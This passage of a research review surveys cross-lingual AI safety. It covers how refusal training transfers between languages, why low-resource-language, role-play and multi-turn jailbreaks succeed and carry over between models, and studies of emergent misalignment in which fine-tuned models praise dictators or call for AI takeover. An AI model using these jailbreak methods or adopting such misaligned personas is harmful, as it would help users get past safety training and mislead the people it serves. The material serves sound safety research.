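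Ivanova tested only one model. The requests were machine-translated and then checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not native command of the three languages tested. Bad translations could make harmful requests harder to recognise, and that risk is greatest for Bashkir. The compliance rates may also overstate the danger. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24%, but a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16%, presumably because some answers that weren't refusals still contained nothing harmful.

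### Training refusals only in English

To isolate the effect of the training language, researchers need a model that rarely refuses to begin with. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals others had already removed and trained them with DPO on 2,889 English requests, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. They then tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages.

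Safety training in English alone cut the average compliance rate from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model still answered 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages lowered its average to 0.5%, but that training also used 12 times as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

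The researchers also trained separate copies of the smaller model in each of the other 11 languages. Training in English resulted in the lowest average compliance with harmful requests, at 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5%. Training in Latvian resulted in 20.8%. Transfer was also stronger from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. After English training, the model answered 6.2% of harmful requests in Latvian, while after Latvian training it answered 35.0% of those in English.

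For seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian, training in English reduced compliance more than training in the language itself did. This suggests that a model learns to refuse best when trained in a language it handles well, and can then apply much of what it learned to other languages. After English-only training, though, the smaller model was much less likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian questions in the language they were asked in, a problem InstructGPT also had.

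These results may be better than a developer would get with a new model. Llama 3.1 had safety training before someone removed its refusals, and the English examples may have revived traces of that training. The same automated process wrote both the training and test requests, which may also have improved the results. The languages were all European, so the experiment doesn't show how well English training would carry over to Yoruba or Tajik.

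### Pathways that languages share

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that carry refusals from one language to another. For each language, they identified neurons that contributed strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones. They linked two such neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one had an unusually large effect on the other. They call these links safety pathways.

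Each of the other languages shared only a small set of pathways with English. Compliance rates tended to be lower in languages that shared more of them. Interfering with the shared pathways affected refusals far more than interfering with the same number of random pathways.

The researchers then used the pathways to repair refusals. They translated English requests and refusals into the other languages and trained on all of them together, changing only parameters tied to the English safety pathways. That was 0.46% to 0.71% of each model's parameters. These are the compliance rates for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests:

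| Language | AdvBench-x, before | AdvBench-x, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5% | 0.6% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Korean | 19.2% | 0.6% | 52.4% | 2.0% |
| Bengali | 40.1% | 2.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| Swahili | 48.6% | 1.4% | 37.8% | 5.7% |

Because the training included these languages, the table doesn't measure transfer from English. To measure transfer, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data for Gemma 2 9B and tested the model on it. Across five languages, average compliance with the harmful prompts in MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

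A calculation in the paper explains why examples in the other language help. Suppose training combines the loss on English examples with α times the loss on examples in another language. After a small training step, the loss in the other language changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η ( g · gₑ + α‖g‖² )

Here η is the step size, and gₑ and g are the gradients of the English and other-language losses on the shared pathways. A gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises a loss fastest. With English examples alone, α is zero, so the other language improves only if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the English one. The second term comes from the other language's own examples and can't raise that language's loss in this approximation.

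Training on English examples alone left more compliance than training on all the languages, and the size of the gap depended on the model. On MultiJail, Gemma 2 9B's compliance rate was 3.9% after English-only training and 2.3% after training on all the languages. For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 23.4% and 8.3%.

The choice of parameters also mattered more in Qwen3 8B than in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers trained random pathways instead of safety pathways, Qwen complied with 26.9% of the MultiJail requests rather than 8.3%. Llama's compliance fell from 31.9% to 9.0% with random pathways and to 5.0% with safety pathways. Most of the improvement in Llama therefore came from the training examples rather than from the choice of parameters.

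The repair had little effect on general ability, although Qwen3 8B's refusals on a test of unnecessary refusals rose from 1.6% to 5.6%.

### Why toxicity training may spread further than refusal training

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that had found only limited transfer of refusals, even to Chinese. One possible explanation is that reducing toxicity can work by turning down neurons that promote abusive words in many languages, whereas refusing requires the model to recognise that a request is harmful and then act on that.

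Suppose a model recognises 98% of harmful requests in English and 60% in another language. In both languages, it refuses 98% of the requests it recognises as harmful and complies with the rest of the harmful requests. It will then comply with about 4% of harmful requests in English and 41% in the other language, entirely because of the difference in recognition. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, because the languages share a refusal direction but the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English.

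Toxicity is also easier to recognise from individual words. The bleach-and-ammonia request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused contains no offensive words, so a model has to understand the combination to recognise the danger. A weak grasp of a language is likely to hurt that understanding more than it hurts the recognition of insults.

Toxicity training doesn't always transfer to other languages, however. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ordinary fine-tuning of a translation model carried over poorly. Transfer may therefore depend on the training method and the model, as well as the behaviour being trained.

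Krasnodębska and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they also tested their refusal-trained models for toxicity. On two toxicity tests, rates fell from about 20% before training to below 5% in every version, including those trained only in English. The larger English-trained model still complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian. This supports the idea that toxicity is easier to reduce across languages than compliance with harmful requests, but toxicity also started much lower. The smaller model showed little sign of this difference, since English training reduced its average compliance with harmful requests to 2.5%.

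The choice of languages may explain some of the apparent contrast. Refusals failed most often in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, and none of these studies measured toxicity in those languages. With Yoruba excluded, Gemma 2's highest compliance rate in Wang and colleagues' study was 7.9%.

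## Why do jailbreaks work in some languages and carry over between models?

Refusals learned mainly in English weaken in languages such as Yoruba and Tajik. This matters for security only if the model can still answer usefully in those languages, and the usual explanation of multilingual jailbreaks is that it often can. Pretraining gives a model usable skill in many languages, while safety training covers fewer of them. If refusals don't carry over to all the languages the model can use, it will understand and answer harmful requests in some of them.

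Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, named this problem mismatched generalization. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to read it during pretraining, but their safety training probably contained no requests written in it. The models answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues also listed translation into other languages. They distinguished these cases from competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules.

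Models learn many languages in pretraining, and outsiders usually have to guess which of them a commercial model's safety training covered. Researchers disagree about how far refusals spread to the other languages by themselves. Krasnodębska and colleagues' English-only safety training cut average compliance with harmful requests to a few per cent across 12 European languages, so a model can still refuse in a language missing from its safety data.

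Suppose a model understands a share *u* of the harmful requests in some language, and refuses a share *r* of those it understands. It then gives a harmful answer to

u × (1 − r)

of them. If it understands everything in English and refuses 99%, that is 1%. In a language where it understands 70% and refuses 30% of those, it is 49%. In a language where it understands only 10% and never refuses, it is 10%. The greatest danger is therefore in languages the model knows moderately well, and improving its grasp of a language makes it less safe unless its refusals improve too.

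### The first multilingual tests

Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, gave them to GPT-4, and labelled the answers by hand (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023). The table shows the results for six of those languages and for English.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
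| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| isiZulu (Zulu) | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 79% success rate, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the last four languages. No single language came close to that rate. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been only slightly higher, at about 84%, so different requests must often have succeeded in different languages.

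A compliance rate alone can mislead. GPT-4 complied with fewer requests in Hmong than in isiZulu, but it hardly ever refused in Hmong. Most of its Hmong responses were nonsense, off-topic, or a translation of the request into English. Among the clear responses, it complied 86% of the time in Hmong and 76% in isiZulu. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they showed how the attack works but not why, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

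Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, creating MultiJail, the test set that Miao and colleagues later used. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the requests in English. The average was 4.3% for Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 14.9% for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The rate for Bengali was 28.3% and the other two averaged only about 8%, so the amount of text available in a language was at best a rough guide to how often the model gave unsafe answers. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 12.7%, close to the 13.3% that Yong and colleagues found with different requests and machine translation.

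Deng and colleagues then added a widely shared English role-playing prompt to each request. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72.1% in English and to an average of 80.9% in the other languages. GPT-4's rose to 28.3% in English and an average of 40.7% in the others. The rates no longer depended much on how well resourced the language was, perhaps because the added prompt largely determined the response. In Wei and colleagues' terms, competing objectives caused most of the unsafe responses, and the language increased their number further.

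### What has changed since

Translating a harmful request is, on its own, now much less likely to jailbreak a commercial model. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but with only 47 requests the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

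Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with the 83.5% rate that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in Swahili. That figure must come from the runs with the added role-playing prompt, because the published averages imply that ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was at most 16.5% without it. The isiZulu results are better evidence of progress, although the two studies used different requests. GPT-4 complied with 53% of Yong and colleagues' requests, and GPT-4o complied with no more than 10% of Marx and Dunaiski's. Some open models have not caught up, such as Llama 3.1 8B in Wang and colleagues' Yoruba tests.

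Conversations that approach a harmful goal over several turns still worked well. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 of them in machine translation, then had native speakers improve the opening message and adapt the rest to the model's replies. These are the average rates of harmful responses:

| Language | Machine-translated | Led by native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
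| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

English was the least safe language in the machine-translated runs, perhaps partly because the conversations came from a collection of English attacks that had already succeeded. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, since the models gave more irrelevant answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa, where the translations were worst. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the gain in the other languages may have come from people adapting to the model's replies.

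### Treating safety as an exam

A compliance rate mixes together how safe the model is, how hard the request is to refuse, and what the language adds. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each exam question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If pupils of equal ability do worse on one question in the Swahili version of an exam, something about that question is harder in Swahili. In this study the pupils are AI models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response is the right answer. The formula is

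P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

As before, σ converts its input to a value between 0 and 1, here a probability, and an input of zero gives 50%. The first bracket describes the model: θ is its general safety, and δ is how much that safety changes in a given language. The second describes the request: β is how hard it is to refuse in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to all requests, and τ is the further difficulty it adds to this one. The multiplier α is larger for requests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

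For example, if α = 1, a model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of responding safely in English to a request with β = 0. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty and the request adds another 1 in that language, the chance falls to 62%.

Many combinations of these numbers could fit the same data. To narrow them down, the researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, assumed that most other values of τ are close to zero, and used 40 requests whose results varied little between languages as fixed points for comparison. They analyzed 1.9 million responses to MultiJail in ten languages, from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. Another model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 93–97% of a sample.

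The most surprising result is that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The pattern was less widespread than the count suggests, because 16 of the 22 were Grok configurations and many were the same model at a different setting. But the pattern also appeared on a second set of requests, this time with eight GPT configurations among the 22. Llama 3.3 70B was also least safe in English in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests.

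Mismatched generalization doesn't predict this reversed gap. If a model's refusals are already weak in English, they can't get much weaker in other languages, which could explain a small gap but not a reversed one. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of the mechanism, but they suggest that companies may be aiming for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

Other results fit the argument better. In Javanese, 44% of the requests were harder to refuse than in English after allowing for the language's overall effect. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mostly in physical subjects such as theft and weapons, and the gaps were smaller for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier evidence that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract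 ones. If so, refusals spread least between languages for the subjects with the least shared representations.

In low-resource languages, models were also more likely to refuse a request on some of the ten attempts and answer it on others. Testing each request only once can therefore miss a failure that a persistent user would find.

### Misunderstood, mistranslated or culturally foreign

The term τ covers whatever the rest of the formula can't explain, so it shows where the failures are without identifying their cause. The model may understand too little of the request to see that it is harmful, but then it should also struggle to help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, and that earlier scoring methods exaggerated their success by giving too little weight to the quality of the answers. Yong and colleagues' labels had this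 weakness because they recorded whether GPT-4 engaged with a request, not how useful its answer was.

Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer than it is, if testers count a confused reply as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases. Correcting for them changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point. So poor comprehension is unlikely to explain much in recent commercial models, at least in these ten languages. It may matter more in languages like Hmong and in small models.

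Bad translations can distort the test results in either direction. A model can't help with a request that the translation has garbled, and it may be marked down for answering one that the translation has made harmless. In MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues found that a request about hot-wiring a car had been translated as one about warming a car. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found problems in 11%, even though native speakers had supposedly written them. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it accounted for some of the extreme cases.

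*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a similar check on 296 machine-translated requests. An AI judge rated only 74.0% of the Igbo translations fully faithful, but found that 93.6% kept the harmful intent. For Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, at least 97.6% kept it. These figures depend on how well the AI judge understands the languages.

Even a correct translation may not fit the culture. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of τ. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American institutions or wording that sounded less threatening in their language. The sample is too small to show how often such mismatches cause failures.

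Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested culture more directly. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful English requests, then rewrote them to suit local language and customs. The researchers did not look at the models' answers. They measured how much of the English refusal signal the requests produced inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

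Retained signal = 100 × (r · d) / (r · r)

*r* is the English refusal direction, and *d* is the corresponding difference between harmful and harmless requests in the other language. A score of 100% means harmful requests in that language shift the model along the English direction as far as they do in English, and a negative score means they shift it the opposite way. Each cell gives the score for literal translations, then for localised requests, at one middle layer.

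| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Almost none of the signal remained, except for Swahili in Llama. Localising the requests changed the score by at most about three percentage points. Most of the loss came with the change of language itself. If unfamiliar cultural references were the main problem, the literal translations should have kept much more of the signal.

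Oppong and colleagues go further and suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal, because literal and localised requests produced nearly the same shift, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. But both shifts are measured from the same set of harmless requests, which makes them look more alike. A model can also represent two phrasings similarly without understanding either. Poor comprehension therefore remains a possible explanation for these small models, and low scores don't measure how often the models would have given harmful answers.

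Other tests can't separate the effects of culture and language at all. *LSR* (2026), a set of 14 test requests for West African languages, compares plain English requests with translations that also add a local cultural framing, so either change could explain a difference in results.

### Filters outside the model

Companies often place separate filters around a model to screen requests or answers. Someone testing a commercial product from outside may not know whether the model or a filter stopped a request, or which of them failed. According to *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), filters have more trouble telling jailbreaks from ordinary requests in low-resource languages because there are few labelled examples to train them on.

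Weak filters may explain some failures of commercial products, including GPT-4 in 2023, but they can't explain why open models that researchers ran themselves also refused less in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Internally, those models often separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in these languages too. The explanation that fits the most evidence is that refusal carries over between languages less well than the model's skills do, but the Grok results show that this doesn't hold for every model.

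### Why one model's jailbreak works on another

Shared representations may also explain why a jailbreak made for one model often works on another. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. The researchers used the average of the ten scores to measure an attack's strength and the highest to determine whether it had succeeded.

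Repetition made a large difference. For nearly one attack prompt in five, the ten answers ranged from completely safe to completely harmful.

To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the prompts with the most similar representations, and calculated

Similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either)

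If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The prompts need to be harmless, since two models could represent harmful prompts similarly just because both models refuse them.

The more similar two models' representations were, the better an attack's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. This doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but no highly similar pair had poor transfer. The trend was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Models with similar representations may also have similar training data, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the representations are responsible.

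Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model, the student, on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its ability to refuse, but none of the other model's responses to such requests. In one case, they trained Qwen 2.5 14B on Gemma 2 27B's answers, and the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100.

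After this training, attacks that were strong against the student worked better on the model it had imitated. The same happened in the other two pairs tested, Qwen learning from Llama and Llama from Qwen. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the students learned nothing directly about how the other models handle harmful requests. But the experiment covered only three pairs and one training setup, and fine-tuning may have changed the students in other ways that affect transfer. The first version of the paper calls the effect causal, while the abstract of the version published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, says that raising similarity "systematically increases transfer".

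The published version also reports that attacks asking a model to adopt a persona carried over between models far more often than ciphers. A persona works through the meaning of ordinary language, which different models represent in similar ways. A cipher works only if a model has learned to decode it but not to refuse what it decodes, which may be true of only one model. The comparison is qualitative, but it fits mismatched generalization. By the same reasoning, a request in isiZulu should carry over only between models that know isiZulu well enough to answer but fail to refuse in it.

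An attack can exploit a model's representations and still not transfer to other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that directly changed a language model's internal activations. They worked on that model but failed on others, whose activations are arranged differently. Its later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this to explain why image-based jailbreaks often fail to transfer. Every model receives text as words or pieces of words, but each has its own way of converting an image into activations. In tests, image-based jailbreaks could transfer between models that arranged their converted images similarly enough. Representing similar meanings is not enough for these attacks to transfer if the activations are arranged differently. Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between separately trained models, whose activations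 had to be rotated before they matched.

Different attacks on the same model may also share a mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's activations with a correction derived from one type of jailbreak also weakened other types with quite different wording. Effective jailbreaks made the model represent the request as noticeably less harmful. A language unfamiliar to the model may have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

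Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a flaw in the models' representations, not just gaps in safety training. Their experiment is also compatible with the two working together. A gap in safety training can explain why one model fails on a prompt, and similar representations can explain why another model fails on the same prompt. They recommend relying more on filters outside the model, which developers can inspect and update separately. Filters for low-resource languages would need labelled examples, which are currently lacking.

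## Can fine-tuning in one language or task change behaviour in others?

Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Because languages and tasks share parameters, training meant for one can alter behaviour in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for AI to take over the world. They named this behaviour emergent misalignment.

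The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 in advance and picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better estimate. Most studies of the effect use a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense.

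Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. This difference may not hold for smaller models. Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The versions trained without the security-course requests gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained with them did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

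Nobody planned the effect or trained the models to show it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that few of the experts Betley and colleagues surveyed before publishing had expected it.

### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have over 200 billion parameters, were consistently more misaligned in both training runs. In one test, the models had to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

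Other training data produces the same effect, even in much smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that Qwen 32B gave misaligned answers to general questions 18–39% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The most misaligned open model in the original study did so 6% of the time. The effect appeared in every model tested, down to 0.5 billion parameters. After the sports training, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport, so the models weren't just repeating their training data.

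Training on advice may cause more misalignment than training on code partly because of its format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, can greatly alter how much misalignment they cause.

### A harmful character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features that had become more active after training on bad answers, then added each one to the original model's activations to see its effect.

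Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one normally activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. It was also more active in every misaligned model than in any aligned model in the comparison.

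Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad code or bad advice more likely, which reduces the loss on the narrow training data, but it also affects answers on other subjects. Some reasoning models that the team rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

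Nadaf tested whether such a character exists before the harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. The differences found in four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would predict. Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data:

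h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here *h* is the original activations, *h*′ is what remains after removing the persona directions, and the columns of *U* are those directions. Removing them reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

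The second result is more convincing. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the fall to zero doesn't show that the directions are responsible only for its spread. But the evidence does extend beyond one model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62%. Web documents that activated the features often told stories about villains and domination.

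### Which tasks spread it

Most early studies varied only the topic of the training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied topic and task separately, combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 4,100 bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, then tested it on all 12. One bad summary turned a warning about holding too much of an employer's stock into a recommendation.

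Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and changing the topic affected it less than changing the task. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell someone what to do. The table shows the average misalignment rate across all 12 cells for each training task.

| Model | Trained on advice | Trained on tutoring | Trained on critique | Trained on summarising |
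|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 22.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.3% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 24.2% |

The average barely changed with the training topic. For OLMo, it was 46.1% after training on medicine, 45.5% after sport and 47.9% after finance. The figures for summarising may be low partly because the training data was milder. The researchers accepted bad summaries that their judge scored as less harmful than the bad answers for other tasks.

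Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model that they trained from scratch on meaningless symbols. Each task was a rule for choosing part of a sequence, such as its most frequent element, and each rule had an alternative, such as choosing the least frequent. After the model had learned the main rules, the researchers trained it for ten steps on the alternative answer to one task in one domain. The share of alternative answers to that task rose by 84–93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points, depending on how similar the rules were.

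This model was not trained on any text about villains, so a fault can spread between tasks without a persona if they share the same computation. In language models, a persona may be one of several things that tasks share.

Misalignment can spread through harmless training data. Training a fresh copy of Llama on a misaligned copy's answers to maths problems raised its misalignment rate on advice and critique in medicine and sport from 6.7% to 25.6%. Training on the misaligned copy's answers to everyday questions, with harmful answers removed, raised it to 57.6%. Checking each training example for harmful content would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

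### Can good examples reverse it?

Retraining on good answers from almost any cell of the grid reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever cell had caused it. Wang and colleagues got similar results with GPT-4o after training it on insecure code. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code left 0.1% of its answers misaligned, and a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject can apparently stop misalignment from spreading without fully removing the behaviour that was originally trained.

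Some of these repairs may be less robust than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model, and another round of risky advice barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again.

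### From English to other languages

The experiments so far trained and tested models in English. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends them to other languages. Researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English data, then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

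Misalignment appeared in all eight languages. The languages seemed to share a misalignment direction inside the model, and the effect was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with that direction. The abstract gives no rates, so the effect in the least affected languages could have been serious or barely measurable.

Refusals also depend on a direction that languages share, and they are weaker in languages where the overlap is poor. If misalignment follows the same pattern, harmful training in English should do the most damage in the languages that English safety training protects best. A test in English would then be fairly good at detecting the damage, but not at measuring it in other languages. The harmful training might do less damage in Yoruba than in English, for example, yet the model might still comply with more harmful requests in Yoruba because its refusals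 there were weaker to begin with.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour more in conditions that testers don't usually check. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text, on narrow harmful data. The model's misalignment rate was 41% in text-only tests and 71% in tests that included images.

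### Harmless training in nine languages

Most people who fine-tune a model use harmless data and just want it to do a job better. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects refusals. They used an AI model to write 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, separately on each version, then gave the models 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language.

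The largest highlighted increase was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese. Tests in English showed little sign of this problem, since training in English barely changed the model's compliance in English and training in other languages generally reduced it.

Smaller models changed more, and not always in the same direction. The table gives compliance rates before and after training for three of them.

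| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
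| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

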